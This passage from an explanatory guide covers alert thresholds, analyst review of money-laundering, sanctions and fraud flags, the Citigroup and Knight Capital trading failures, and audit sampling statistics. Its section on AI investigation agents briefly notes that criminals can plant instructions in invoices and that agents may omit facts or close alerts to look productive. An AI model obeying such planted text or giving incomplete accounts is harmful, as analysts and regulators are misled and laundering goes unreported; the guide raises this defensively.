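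This defence is partly right. Had the bank lowered its threshold in 2020 without hiring anyone, an extra 16,000 cases a month would have gone to the same investigators. In 2024, after the change, it had 200,000 alerts with no investigator assigned. Any threshold also has to let some reportable cases through, because the bank could be sure of catching them all only by investigating everyone. Legal 500 itself recommends "an objective false-negative tolerance", a limit, set in advance, on how many missed cases are acceptable, and notes that the bank lacked one for most of the period.

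But managers also decide how much capacity to have, at least over a few years. If a bank sets its threshold so that the queue fits its current staff, the staff will always appear to be sufficient, because investigators finish their cases on time and managers see no backlog. The bank can then cite its manageable queue as evidence that it doesn't need more people. International Business Times' *Bank of America Hit With $1.2 Billion Penalty Over Money Laundering Failures* reports Treasury's view that Bank of America had put revenue ahead of compliance resources.

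The yields also weaken the defence that the bank was short of staff. If some groups below the threshold were more likely to be reportable than some above it, the bank could have found more suspicious activity with the same staff by investigating the ones below instead. Suppose 1,000 groups above the threshold have a yield of 30% and 1,000 below it have a yield of 45%. Swapping them would produce 150 more SARs from the same number of investigations. There might still be other reasons not to swap them, for example if the groups above the threshold involve terrorism.

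To justify a limit rather than fit it to staffing, an institution should first estimate what lies below the threshold, then decide what rate of missed errors it can accept, and only then work out how many people it needs. Bank of America's "permissible" loss of SARs does not seem to be a tolerance of this kind, because the bank had presented the change as a way to reduce its caseload, and yields near 40% are hard to call acceptable under any standard. The OCC's December 2024 order, as quoted in Vixio's *Bank Of America Hit By Cease And Desist Order*, had already found a "systemic failure" to ensure appropriate thresholds for opening a case.

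It also helps to ask what would make the institution change its threshold. The threshold probably reflects the risk if a bad result from a sample of cases below it would lead to a change, and the budget if only a change in the number of staff would.

Hiring reviewers takes time, so an institution may have to keep a threshold too high for a while. Someone other than the manager responsible for the queue should approve this, and the record should include the estimated number of missed errors and a date by which the threshold will come down. At the invented lender, lowering the threshold from 70 back to 60 would take 250 hours of review a month, or 1.7 reviewers. If the lender can't spare them until the spring, its board should know that about 300 more wrong decisions will go through unflagged each month until then.

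## Reviewing the flagged cases

The threshold determines which cases reach an analyst. She then checks whether each flag is correct, knowing that most are false alarms.

### Three cases from opening to closure

Suppose a US bank's software raises a money-laundering alert on a café owner who has made seven cash deposits of between $9,000 and $9,900 in three weeks. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so he may be splitting his deposits to avoid a report. The analyst first checks which rule and transactions triggered the alert. She then looks up his type of business, the turnover he predicted when he opened the account and any earlier alerts. Next she examines the rest of the account, especially where the money went. His deposits come to about $66,000, and if his tax return shows sales of $50,000 a month, the café alone can't explain them. She can have his branch ask him about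 the money, but nobody may tell him about a suspicious activity report (SAR). If she finds a good explanation, she records it and closes the alert. Otherwise she escalates it to an investigator, who decides whether the bank must file a SAR. The bank doesn't need to prove a crime, and it generally has 30 days to file after detecting the facts that require a report.

An analyst reviewing a possible sanctions match has to establish whether the flagged person is the one on the list. Suppose a customer sends $4,000 to Maria Petrova, and the software holds the payment because a similar name is on the sanctions list of the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). The analyst compares the recipient with the listed woman by full name, date of birth, nationality, address and passport number. If one was born in 1991 and the other in 1958, the analyst records the difference and releases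 the payment. If the analyst has only the recipient's name, she asks for more details, and the payment stays on hold. If everything agrees, she escalates the case, and the bank must block or reject the payment, even if it looks innocent, and report it to OFAC within ten business days.

Analysts have less time to review suspected card fraud. Suppose the software blocks a €640 purchase from an online electronics shop. The analyst checks whether the cardholder has used this shop, device and delivery address before. She then calls the cardholder on a number that has long been on file, since a fraudster may have supplied a newer one. If the cardholder made the purchase, the analyst lifts the block and records a false alarm. If not, she cancels the card and looks for other payments by the same thief. If nobody answers, she has to decide from the data alone, and wrongly keeping the block usually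 costs less than wrongly lifting it.

### How the stated reason narrows the search

In individual review, the analyst asks whether a decision is right, but when a case arrives with a reason for suspicion, she tends to ask only whether that reason has an innocent explanation. Suppose the café owner produces contracts showing that he catered several weddings in June. That explains the cash, so the analyst closes the alert. But the day after the last deposit, he wired $60,000 to a furniture exporter. The weddings don't explain the wire, and the alert didn't list it because it broke no rule.

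At the invented lender, too, the software may flag an application for a missing payslip when the real problem is a second loan that the applicant didn't mention. Suppose 400 of the 1,200 wrong decisions in the queue are wrong for a reason unrelated to the flag. A reviewer who tests only the stated reason can't catch those 400. If she catches 75% of the other 800, her overall catch rate is 50%, and catching all 800 would raise it only to 67%.

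It's better to show the reviewer the reason for the flag than to hide it, because the reason usually contains useful information. She can deal with that reason first, and then ask what she would object to in the file if there had been no flag. This takes longer, and on most files she will find nothing more.

### The break-even condition in the queue

The flag still helps the reviewers far more than it hurts them. Reviewers who catch half of the errors and wrongly override 3% of correct decisions did more harm than good when they read every decision. When they read only the 5,000 flagged decisions, they correct 600 errors and wrongly override 114 correct decisions. This takes 500 hours and reduces the lender's wrong decisions for the month from 2,000 to 1,514.

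With errors this common, the condition is easy to meet. At a 50% catch rate, the reviewers would break even with a wrongful override rate of almost 16%. If they kept that rate at 3% but caught only 10% of the errors, they would correct 120 decisions and wrongly change 114 correct ones. A lender should therefore expect much more of its reviewers than breaking even, because it could truthfully report that exception review improves its decisions even if the reviewers miss nine errors in ten.

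Money-laundering alerts may be right much less often. Suppose 50 in every 1,000 deserve a report. An analyst with the same two rates would escalate 25 of them, along with about 29 alerts about customers who had done nothing suspicious. She would do slightly more harm than good if both mistakes were equally bad, but most people would consider a missed report worse, since it may let a laundering operation continue, while an unnecessary one mainly wastes an investigator's time. Unnecessary reports can hurt customers too, because a bank may close the account of someone it has repeatedly reported.

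### Discounting alarms after many false ones

An analyst who has closed 19 false alarms in a row may not take the twentieth alert seriously. She may see the evidence and still not believe it, which is different from overlooking a rare target.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had students work on a demanding task while alarms went off, 25%, 50% or 75% of which were genuine. For about 90% of the students, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were genuine. Most of the others responded to nearly all of the alarms or nearly none.

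Matching the odds works badly, even though it feels reasonable. If the invented lender's reviewers did this, they would properly read 24% of the 5,000 flagged files, or 1,200. Unless they could tell in advance which files contained errors, those 1,200 files would include only about 288 of the 1,200 errors. If a 24% chance of an error justifies reading one file, it justifies reading every file with the same chance.

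Frequent false alarms don't necessarily lead people to ignore genuine ones. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 warnings from actual air traffic control operations that two aircraft were getting too close. Nearly half were false. Control centres with more false warnings left more warnings unanswered, but the study found no evidence that controllers there ignored genuine ones or reacted more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the warning appeared. They could see the aircraft on their screens, so they didn't have to guess whether a warning was genuine. An analyst who can see the customer's transactions is in a similar position, provided she has time to look at them.

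Repetition also seems to matter. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) found that clinicians accepted fewer computer reminders when they received more of them per visit, and when more of them were repeats for the same patient. It didn't find that clinicians gradually stopped responding to a newly introduced reminder. Both results are about medicine, but they suggest that a bank should worry more about sending the same alert on the same customer every month than about how long its analysts have been in the job.

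### Closing by template

Analysts who have to close 40 alerts a day soon learn which sentences quality control will accept. "Activity consistent with customer profile" fits almost any file, so an analyst can write it without checking whether the activity is consistent.

The greater harm comes when the customer triggers another alert. Suppose the café owner does so in each of the next four months, and each analyst closes the new alert because the earlier ones were closed. Only the first analyst looked at his account, and her explanation covered only the weddings in June, but the fifth analyst opens a file in which four colleagues seem to have examined the account and found nothing.

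A useful note contains a claim that a colleague could check and find false, such as "June catering contracts explain $31,000 of the $66,000; remainder unexplained". A standard form with fields for the amount explained and the document that explains it would have made the first analyst notice the unexplained $35,000.

### Backlogs

A backlog grows whenever more cases arrive than the analysts can close. Suppose a software update raises the invented lender's flags from 5,000 to 7,000 a month. Reading them takes 700 hours and the lender has 600, so 1,000 cases are left over each month. After six months the backlog is 6,000 cases, about 1,440 of them wrong if the error rate hasn't changed, and a new case waits a month to be read. If the lender holds flagged loans until someone has read them, honest applicants wait too. If it pays them out first, the review comes too late to stop the payment. Having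 700 hours a month would only keep the backlog from growing, and clearing it in another six months would take 800.

Crowley and Priamursky attribute Bank of America's 200,000 unassigned alerts in 2024 to a shortage of staff. Reading them at an assumed 30 minutes each would take about 55 people a full year. UBS Financial Services had the same problem on a smaller scale. According to the law firm Miller Chevalier, FinCEN found in its 2018 order that UBS had failed to hire and keep enough compliance staff, which caused backlogs and left it unable to investigate and report suspicious activity on time.

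It's less clear how many of Bank of America's missing reports were due to the queue. Crowley and Priamursky apply the OCC's range of 18% to 44% to suspicious activity that the bank never investigated. Their law firm's *AML Regulatory Roundup* (Lowenstein Sandler, 2026) instead applies it to activity for which the bank filed no SAR, both because the software didn't open a case and because there were too few investigators for the cases already open. If the *Roundup* is right, some of the missing reports concerned customers the software had correctly flagged.

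A backlog can also hide a missed deadline. Under US examiners' guidance, the 30 days for filing a SAR begin when the bank knows or has reason to suspect that the activity is reportable, which may happen only during the review. The 30 days might therefore never begin for an alert that nobody opens. The guidance partly addresses this by recommending a prompt review, and a bank should measure an alert's age from the day the software raised it.

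The sequence in which analysts work through a queue matters even when the queue is short. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes an incident at Citigroup's London trading firm in May 2018. A client wanted to move a large shareholding to the firm from a competitor, so the firm had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. The desk that handled rejections saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares with no price limit. It didn't see the rejected sale until the closing auction was over. The unmatched purchase drove up the price, and when it fell back the next morning, the firm lost $2.7 million.

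The monitoring software didn't link the two rejections or rank alerts by size or urgency, so the desk handled them one after another. If it had shown them together, the desk would probably have seen that sending one without the other was dangerous. A bank can group alerts about the same customer and put first the cases where a delay would do the most damage.

### Citigroup and the 711 warnings

Four years later the same Citigroup firm had a much larger accident. *Final Notice* (2024), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reconstructs it minute by minute. On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the units field instead of the value field, creating a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

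The trader checked the total in a field that multiplied the number of units by the index price. The price feed wasn't working, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the right amount. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

| Time | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 08:56 | A pop-up with 711 messages, of which 18 were visible without scrolling | The trader overrode all the warnings that allowed it |
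| 08:56 | A confirmation box with a total of about $196 billion | The trader clicked "OK" |
| 08:56 | 284 alerts about orders above $25 million | The desk on duty didn't escalate them |
| 08:56 to 09:10 | Automatic suspension of 242 orders | The desk on duty didn't escalate these either |
| 09:07 | A risk screen with a rapidly growing short position of $800 million | The trader investigated and cancelled the orders at 09:10 |
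| 09:31 | An email from a second monitoring team | Nobody replied, and the team followed up four hours later |

By the time the order was cancelled, the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares and several European indices had briefly dropped. The firm lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it almost £62 million in total.

The pop-up failed partly because of how it presented the warnings. Of the 711 messages, the PRA counts 65 hard blocks, which no trader could override. The rest were soft warnings, and one click dismissed them all. One soft warning concerned the total value of the basket, the information the trader needed most. But because of the missing market data, the message stated only that the software couldn't find the value.

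The monitoring teams failed for different reasons. The desk that normally watched these orders had handed over to another desk at 08:48, six minutes before the mistake, because of planned leave. The substitute desk usually looked after outside clients. When the market fell, its staff called around the firm and read newswires to find out why, while the alerts that could have explained the fall were in a monitoring application they were covering for colleagues. The second team had little information because its software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts.

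Automatic limits did better than people that morning. Hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the basket at the start, and the suspensions held back another $163 billion. A hard limit on total value would have stopped the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion, less than a hundredth of the mistaken basket. If a firm turned every warning into a hard block, its traders couldn't place unusual but legitimate orders, but it can reserve hard blocks for amounts that no trader on the desk would ever intend.

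None of the 711 messages alerted the trader to the mistake. The trader finally noticed it on a separate risk screen, where the position kept growing and had the opposite sign from the one the trader expected.

### Knight Capital's 97 emails

Knight Capital, a US broker, received warnings that its staff were not required to read. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how the firm updated its order-routing software in late July 2012. A technician copied the new code to seven of eight servers but missed the eighth, which still contained an abandoned function called Power Peg. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

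On 1 August, between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails to a group of employees. The emails named the routing software and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them. After the opening, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders. In 45 minutes Knight traded more than 397 million shares, and it eventually lost over $460 million.

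Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But their monitoring tool didn't display the limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where this one came from, and nobody used the emails to find out. The technology team then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse because those servers now ran Power Peg too.

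A large firm's computers send thousands of routine error messages, and an employee who investigated each one would do nothing else, so it's easier in hindsight to say that someone at Knight should have read the emails. Knight could have avoided the problem by deciding beforehand which messages counted as alerts. For each alert, a firm needs a named person who must respond, a deadline, and a default action if the deadline passes. If an error mentions a function that the firm abandoned years ago, a sensible default is to keep the new software switched off until someone has explained the error.

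### When a closure becomes a rule

Because repeated alerts wear people out, a bank may decide not to have analysts review the same match twice. Crowley and Priamursky report that once an analyst had cleared an alert as a false match, Bank of America's sanctions software automatically released later payments that met the same criteria. They warn that a single analyst's decision can in this way become a standing instruction without any written explanation.

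This saves a lot of work when the clearance is correct and applies only to the person the analyst checked. If the analyst has established that a customer's sister, born in 1991, isn't the listed Maria Petrova, rechecking her every month adds little. But if analysts clear 1,000 matches, 10 of them wrongly, and each clearance releases 12 later payments a year, the 10 mistakes let through 120 payments a year that no one examines. If the software stores only the name, even a correct clearance can release a payment to the listed Maria Petrova.

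A correct clearance can also become outdated if the cleared party is later sanctioned. According to Mr. Sanctions' blog post *October 13, 2026* (2026), Bank of America learned in March 2022 that the directory it used to route cross-border payments included banks that OFAC had blocked after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In a settlement with OFAC, Bank of America agreed to pay about $11.7 million over 475 apparent violations, which had four separate causes. It is unclear how many of the violations involved reused clearances.

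A safer system would tie each clearance to a particular recipient and account, give it an expiry date, and cancel it whenever the relevant list entry or the customer's details change. A second person could also check the clearance before it becomes a rule. This adds little work because she checks it only once, while the software may apply it for years.

Closures can have a similar effect when a bank uses them to train a model. At the invented lender, the reviewers confirm 4,286 of the 5,000 flagged decisions, and 600 of those confirmations (14%) are wrong. A model trained on the results would learn to treat all 4,286 decisions as correct. If reviewers rarely notice forged payslips, the model would learn to treat files with forged payslips as safe. When the lender tests the model against the reviewers' past decisions, the model could match every one and still miss the same 600 errors.

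### When an AI agent investigates first

Some banks have begun to use AI agents for part of the analyst's work. Before the analyst opens an alert, an agent collects the customer's profile and transactions, searches for news about the customer, writes up what it found and recommends closing or escalating the case.

The best independent evidence is about a narrower task, screening names and addresses against sanctions lists. Those matches are much easier to check than a judgement that a café owner's cash is suspicious. In the Federal Reserve Board paper *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) compared large language models with fuzzy matching, the usual software that scores how similar two spellings are. On average, the language models produced 92% fewer false alarms than the best fuzzy method and detected 11% more of the true matches. They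 were also more than 10,000 times slower, so Allen and Hatfield propose using them only when the fuzzy matching result is uncertain.

The evidence is weaker for whole investigations. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which separate agents plan the work, identify the type of crime, gather outside information and check a draft SAR, which a human investigator then revises. The paper presents its developers' own system, so it's better evidence of how such agents work than of how often they are wrong. Companies that sell agents tend to publish the hours saved or the share of alerts closed, but an agent could do very well on both measures by closing every alert.

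A bank that lets an agent close flagged cases on its own needs to know how many errors the agent closes. Suppose the agent at the invented lender closes 80% of the 3,800 false alarms and 10% of the 1,200 errors. The reviewers are left with 1,840 cases, 59% of them wrong, and can spend 16 minutes on each instead of 6. But they no longer see the 120 errors the agent closed. To correct 600 errors as before, they must now catch 56% of those they see, up from 50%, and they may well manage this with nearly three times as long per case. If the agent closed 40% of the errors, they would have to catch 83% of the rest, and the extra time might not be enough.

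If the agent only recommends, the analyst still sees every case, but she reviews the agent's account of the customer's conduct. Suppose the agent writes that the café owner's deposits "are consistent with seasonal catering income" and that it found no negative news about him. She can judge whether this is clear and whether the conclusion follows, but she can't tell from reading it that the agent left out the $60,000 wire or searched for only one spelling of his name. She may therefore approve a well-argued recommendation that is based on wrong or incomplete facts.

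Crowley and Priamursky advise firms to test AI tools for unsupported conclusions, fabricated sources and missed information. An analyst can find the first two by tracing the agent's statements to the records, especially if each statement links to one. Missed information is harder to find because there is no statement to trace. She has to check the account herself, preferably before she reads the agent's recommendation. The agent can help by listing the accounts, dates and spellings it searched, so she knows what it didn't search.

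The agent may also read text that the customer wrote, such as invoices and payment references. A criminal can put instructions for the agent in an invoice, and if the agent follows them, its report on him will look ordinary.

Checking the records uses up some of the time the agent saves. If an analyst needs 30 minutes to investigate an alert without the agent, 3 to read the agent's account and 15 to check it against the records, the bank saves 12 minutes per alert. It can save 27 only if she accepts the agent's account of what the customer did without checking it.

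## Drawing an audit sample and reading the result

The invented lender learns nothing about its other 95,000 decisions by reviewing the flagged cases, with or without an AI agent. Of those decisions, 800 are wrong, but the lender doesn't know that. It can estimate the number of wrong decisions from an audit sample if it defines errors beforehand, draws cases at random and has someone decide each one from scratch. An estimate from a few hundred cases is less precise than many managers expect.

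### Defining the decisions and the errors

The auditor first defines the population, which is the set of decisions she wants to draw a conclusion about, such as "all unflagged decisions in May." She should then check her list against a count from another system. If the decision log for May has 95,000 entries, but the lender sent loans or refusals to 95,600 applicants, then 600 decisions cannot enter the sample, and the problem that kept them out of the log may also have made them wrong.

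Next she decides what counts as an error. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, gives an example in *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009), its edition of the international auditing standard on sampling. A payment booked to the wrong customer's account may not count as a misstatement when the auditor is testing the total that all customers owe, because the total is still right. Similarly, an income figure that is €200 too high makes the lender's decision wrong only if the correct figure would have changed it. The lender may also want to count faulty data, but it should do so separately.

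One file can also contain several errors. The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a handbook for US bank examiners, gives an example where one mortgage breaks a credit reporting law and another breaks both that law and a law on settlement costs. The examiners count two violations of the credit reporting law and one of the settlement cost law, and report them separately. In another example, they want to know how many loans break the appraisal rules, so a loan that breaks two of those rules counts once.

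Some files will be missing. Under ISA 530, if the auditor can't test a case by any suitable method, she must count it as an error. Leaving such cases out assumes that the lost files have the same error rate as the rest. Suppose the lender draws 400 cases, can't find 6 of the files and finds 3 errors in the others. The error rate is about 0.8% without the missing files and 2.25% if they count as errors. The auditor should report both figures, since the difference shows how much the result depends on the lender's record-keeping.

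### Drawing cases at random

Each decision must have the same chance of selection, so the auditor numbers the list and has a computer generate random numbers. She shouldn't pick cases by eye, because she might skip thick files without meaning to. She should save the numbers so that a colleague can check that nobody swapped an awkward file for an easier one. She should also make sure that no number occurs twice. The OCC's example of 64 random numbers contains 898 and 1,819 twice each, so an examiner who used it would read only 62 loans.

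A targeted sample can't provide an overall error rate, as another of the OCC's examples shows. Examiners suspect that a bank is still counting interest on loans that borrowers may never repay. Of 100 such loans, they read the 4 riskiest and 20 of the other 96. They find errors in all 4 of the riskiest loans and in 1 of the other 20. If those 20 are typical, about 9 of the 100 loans are wrong, but applying the sample's error rate of 21% (5 of 24) to all 100 would give 21. The OCC lets examiners report only that they read 24 loans and found 5 errors, which still shows that the bank has at least 5.

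Auditors can make the same mistake with large transactions. The Institute of Singapore Chartered Accountants (ISCA) gives the example of an auditor who tests every sale above S$10,000. She can't project the result to smaller sales, which she has to test separately.

Random and targeted sampling work well together. Fannie Mae's *Quality Insider* (2021) suggests that lenders find the most common defects in their random sample and then look for other loans that might have them. Fannie Mae requires targeted reviews, which must also cover loans whose borrowers default soon after the payout.

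### Separating flagged from unflagged decisions

If the invented lender draws 400 cases from all 100,000 decisions, about 380 will be unflagged and 20 flagged. It should expect about 8 errors, 5 of them among the 20 flagged cases. The sample gives a rough error rate for the whole process but a poor estimate of the rate in either group.

The lender should therefore draw two samples, for example 400 unflagged cases and 100 flagged ones. Suppose the auditor finds 3 errors in the unflagged sample and 24 in the flagged one. She can't simply add them up, because 27 errors in 500 cases would suggest a rate of 5.4%, far above the true 2%. Flagged cases make up a fifth of her sample but only a twentieth of the lender's decisions. She has to weight each rate by the group's share of all decisions:

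0.95 × 0.75% + 0.05 × 24% ≈ 1.9%

A reviewer may also have changed a flagged decision after the software made it. The auditor should therefore record both whether the software's recommendation was right and whether the reviewer's final decision was. The 24% applies to the software's recommendations, and the rate that customers experience should be lower if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce.

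### Re-performing each case

Before the auditor re-performs each decision, a colleague has to remove anything in the file that reveals the original result or what happened afterwards. A signed contract shows that the lender approved the loan, and a payment reminder shows that the borrower later fell behind. The colleague also removes the score, the flag and earlier reviewers' comments, and mixes approvals with refusals. The auditor should work from the evidence that was available on the day of the decision, plus anything she obtains to check whether that evidence was genuine.

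Reviewers should not audit their own departments. Fannie Mae's *D1-1-02, Lender Quality Control Staffing and Outsourcing of the Quality Control Process* (2019) requires staff who check closed loans to be independent of the departments that sell, underwrite and close them.

If the auditor's decision differs from the original, either could be wrong, so a second person should find out which. This matters a great deal when errors are rare. The 400 unflagged cases in the sample should contain only 3 or 4 real errors. If the auditor wrongly faults 1% of correct decisions, she will also report about 4 false errors, and the lender would think its error rate was about twice as high as it is.

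If a second person checks only the cases where the reviewer disagreed with the original decision, they can remove her false findings but will not catch the errors she missed. The second person should therefore also redo some cases where she agreed. According to Fannie Mae's *Beyond the Guide*, a lender that pays an outside firm to review its loans must re-check 10% of the firm's work every month for missed or incorrect findings.

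The auditor then classifies the errors by how much harm they did, whom they harmed and what the cases have in common. A wrongful refusal and a loan the customer could never afford each count as one error in the rate, but a lender might respond to them differently. If several errors come from the same broker or the same week, ISA 530 suggests finding and auditing every case with that feature.

### How many cases to draw

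If a share *p* of the decisions is wrong, a randomly drawn decision is right with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* decisions in the sample are right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This treats the draws as independent, which is accurate enough if the sample is a small part of the population.

The auditor wants to be confident of finding at least one error if the rate is as high as *p*. If *C* is her confidence level, usually 95%, the chance of finding none should be no more than 1 − *C*:

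(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing gives the sample size:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

For an error rate of 1% and a confidence level of 95%, this is −2.996 / −0.01005, or 298.1, so she needs 299 cases.

The rule of three is a shortcut for small *p*: at 95% confidence, the sample size is about 3 / *p*. It works because ln(1 − *C*) is almost exactly −3 at that confidence level, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Conversely, if *n* cases contain no error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 / *n*.

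| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed at 90% confidence | At 95% | At 99% | Hours of re-performance at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 749 |
| 0.5% | 460 | 598 | 919 | 150 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 | 75 |
| 3% | 76 | 99 | 152 | 25 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 | 15 |
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 | 7 |

The sample sizes from 1% upwards come from the OCC, and the same formula gives the other two rows. The formula doesn't depend on the total number of decisions, because if 1% of them are wrong, each random draw has a 1% chance of picking an error, whether the lender makes 20,000 decisions or 20 million.

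These samples work only if the auditor finds no errors. Suppose the invented lender draws 299 unflagged cases to show that its error rate is below 1%. The true rate is 0.84%, so the claim is correct, but the sample has a 92% chance of containing at least one error. One error raises the OCC's upper limit to 1.58%, and five raise it to 3.48%. A lender that expects to find a few errors needs a larger sample, or should estimate the rate instead of trying to prove it is below a limit.

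The auditor must fix the limit and the confidence level before she draws the cases. If she finds one error in 299 cases, she may be tempted to draw 174 more. If those contain no errors, she has one error in 473, which would support a limit of 1% if she had planned a sample of that size from the start. But a process with an error rate of exactly 1% can now pass on either the first sample or the enlarged one, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. The OCC tells examiners who want to test more items to draw a new sample.

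### What no errors and three errors mean

Suppose the invented lender re-performs 400 unflagged cases, which takes 100 hours, and finds no errors. By the rule of three, the true error rate could still be about 0.75%, or about 710 wrong decisions among 95,000, so the lender can't report that its unflagged decisions are free of errors.

Even the limit of 710 is too low here, because there are really 800 errors. With that many, a sample of 400 has a 3.4% chance of containing none, so this lender would have been unlucky. A limit set at 95% confidence can be too low in up to 5% of samples.

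Suppose the auditor finds three errors. Her best estimate of the error rate is 3 / 400, or 0.75%, the same figure that was the upper limit before. Her 95% interval runs from about 0.15%, the rate at which only 2.5% of samples would contain three or more errors, to about 2.2%, the rate at which only 2.5% would contain three or fewer. For the lender's 95,000 decisions, that interval corresponds to between about 150 and 2,100 wrong ones.

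This is a very wide range for 100 hours of work, and halving it takes roughly four times as many cases. If the lender re-performed 1,600 and found 12 errors, the interval would be 0.4% to 1.3%, or about 370 to 1,240 wrong decisions, but this would take 400 of its 600 hours. Three errors in 400 still show that the unflagged decisions are very unlikely to be as bad as the flagged ones, but they can't show whether the error rate fell from 0.9% last month to 0.7% this month.

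A test at 95% confidence would reveal a problem of a given size 95% of the time if there was one. People often misread the confidence level. The FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, which compares the methods of seven large audit firms, explains it as a 95% probability that the balance is not materially misstated, which is strictly wrong. Suppose nine lenders in ten have an error rate of 2% and the tenth makes no errors. An auditor draws 149 cases from each, enough to detect a 2% rate with 95% confidence. Among the lenders with clean samples, about 31% would still have the 2% rate, because there were so many bad lenders to begin with. An auditor who has other reasons to distrust a process shouldn't be too reassured by one clean sample.

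### Sampling by value or customer group

Stratifying means dividing a population into groups and sampling each one separately. Suppose 1,900 of the lender's 95,000 unflagged decisions concern loans above €20,000. A random sample of 400 would include about 8 of them. If all 8 were right, the error rate for large loans could still be 31%.

If the lender instead draws 200 large loans and 200 others, and finds no errors in either group, it can put an upper limit of about 1.5% on the error rate for large loans. However, the limit for all the other decisions doubles from 0.75% to 1.5%. This tradeoff may be worthwhile if one bad large loan costs as much as 50 bad small ones.

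A lender that wants to rule out an error rate of 1% in each of five age groups needs 299 cases from each group. Reviewing all 1,495 would take 374 hours. A single sample that draws from each group in proportion to its size takes much less time to review and guarantees that every group is represented, but it gives only one overall result for all customers.

In an OCC example, a bank makes loans through three channels, and examiners draw 18 loans from the first, 8 from the second and 5 from the third. They find two errors, both in the third channel. Five loans are too few to estimate that channel's error rate precisely, and by the same method as above, the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 85%. The OCC gives no separate limit for the channel and suggests that examiners might draw a new sample from it.

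Auditors of accounts often give every unit of money the same chance of selection, so a €40,000 loan is 40 times as likely to enter the sample as a €1,000 loan. This method finds overstated amounts efficiently. It is much better for examining a lender's losses than its customers' complaints, because refused applicants received no money to sample and small loans would rarely appear. To find wrongful refusals, the lender should sample individual decisions instead.

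### How real schemes choose their sample sizes

Mortgage lenders, bank examiners and auditors all use samples, but they want different things from them.

| Scheme | Who checks what | Sample size | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae, fixed share | A lender checks its closed loans | 10% of monthly production | A defect rate whose precision depends on the lender's size |
| Fannie Mae, statistical | The same | At least 95% confidence and 2% precision | A defect rate within about 2 percentage points |
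| OCC | An examiner tests a bank | 22 to 459 cases, if the examiner expects no errors | An upper limit of 1% to 10% |
| PCAOB | An auditor tests a company's controls | No fixed size; 60 in one example | A rate of failures probably no higher than 5% |
| ISA 530 | The same, in countries that use the standard | No fixed size | Depends on the auditor's judgement |

Fannie Mae's 10% rule is easy to follow, but it gives small lenders too little information and large ones more than they need. Suppose 5% of a lender's loans are defective. If it makes 200 loans a month, it will review 120 in six months and know its defect rate to within almost 4 percentage points. If it makes 10,000 a month, it will review 6,000 and know the rate to within about half a point. The statistical option would require either lender to review roughly 456 loans, if the precision has to hold for the six-month period in Fannie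 Mae's rule. That is less than a tenth of what the large lender would review under the 10% rule. Lenders must also sample the loans they made separately from those they bought, since the two groups may have quite different defects.

*AS 2315* is the US standard on audit sampling from the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It gives the example of an auditor who can accept a failure rate of up to 5% in a control, such as a required approval. If she tests 60 items and finds no failures, she may rely on the control. If she finds two or more, the risk that the true rate is above 5% may be too high. The formula gives nearly the same sample size, 59.

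ISA 530 prescribes neither a sample size nor a confidence level. The FRC found that the seven firms generally required 90–95% confidence for the most serious risks but only 33–50% for low risks. These levels apply to all the audit evidence combined, so the sample may need to provide only part of that confidence. Some audit teams overestimated what they had learned from other tests and drew too few items. A lender should therefore be careful about copying auditors' small samples. If its only evidence is a sample of 69 files with no errors, a process with a 1% error rate would give that result half the time.

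### Errors that are too rare to find

Suppose 1 in 5,000 of the unflagged decisions is disastrous, such as approving a loan that a criminal took out in the name of someone who will now lose her home. The lender makes 19 such disastrous decisions a month. A sample of 400 has a 7.7% chance of containing at least one. For a 95% chance, the lender would need to re-perform nearly 15,000 cases, which would take its four reviewers more than six months.

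A lender could combine the samples from a whole year. If 4,800 cases contained no disastrous errors, the rate would probably be below 0.06%, but that could still mean almost 60 a month. No reasonable random sample would have caught Citigroup's $444 billion basket in advance. For errors that are both rare and severe, a lender should rely on targeted searches and on controls that stop the decision, such as a limit on the amount.

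The calculations so far assume that the auditor recognises every error she draws. If she sees the original decision first and accepts half of the wrong ones, her chance of finding no errors in 400 unflagged cases rises from 3.4% to 18.5%, so the lender is more likely to be falsely reassured. She would need about twice as many cases to make up for this, and even a larger sample wouldn't reveal errors that no auditor could recognise.

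### Errors explained away as isolated

A manager who sees three errors in a sample of 400 may have an explanation for each. An employee mistyped a figure, a server failed for an hour, and one applicant had an unusual contract. He may then conclude that none of these will happen again and report an error rate of zero.

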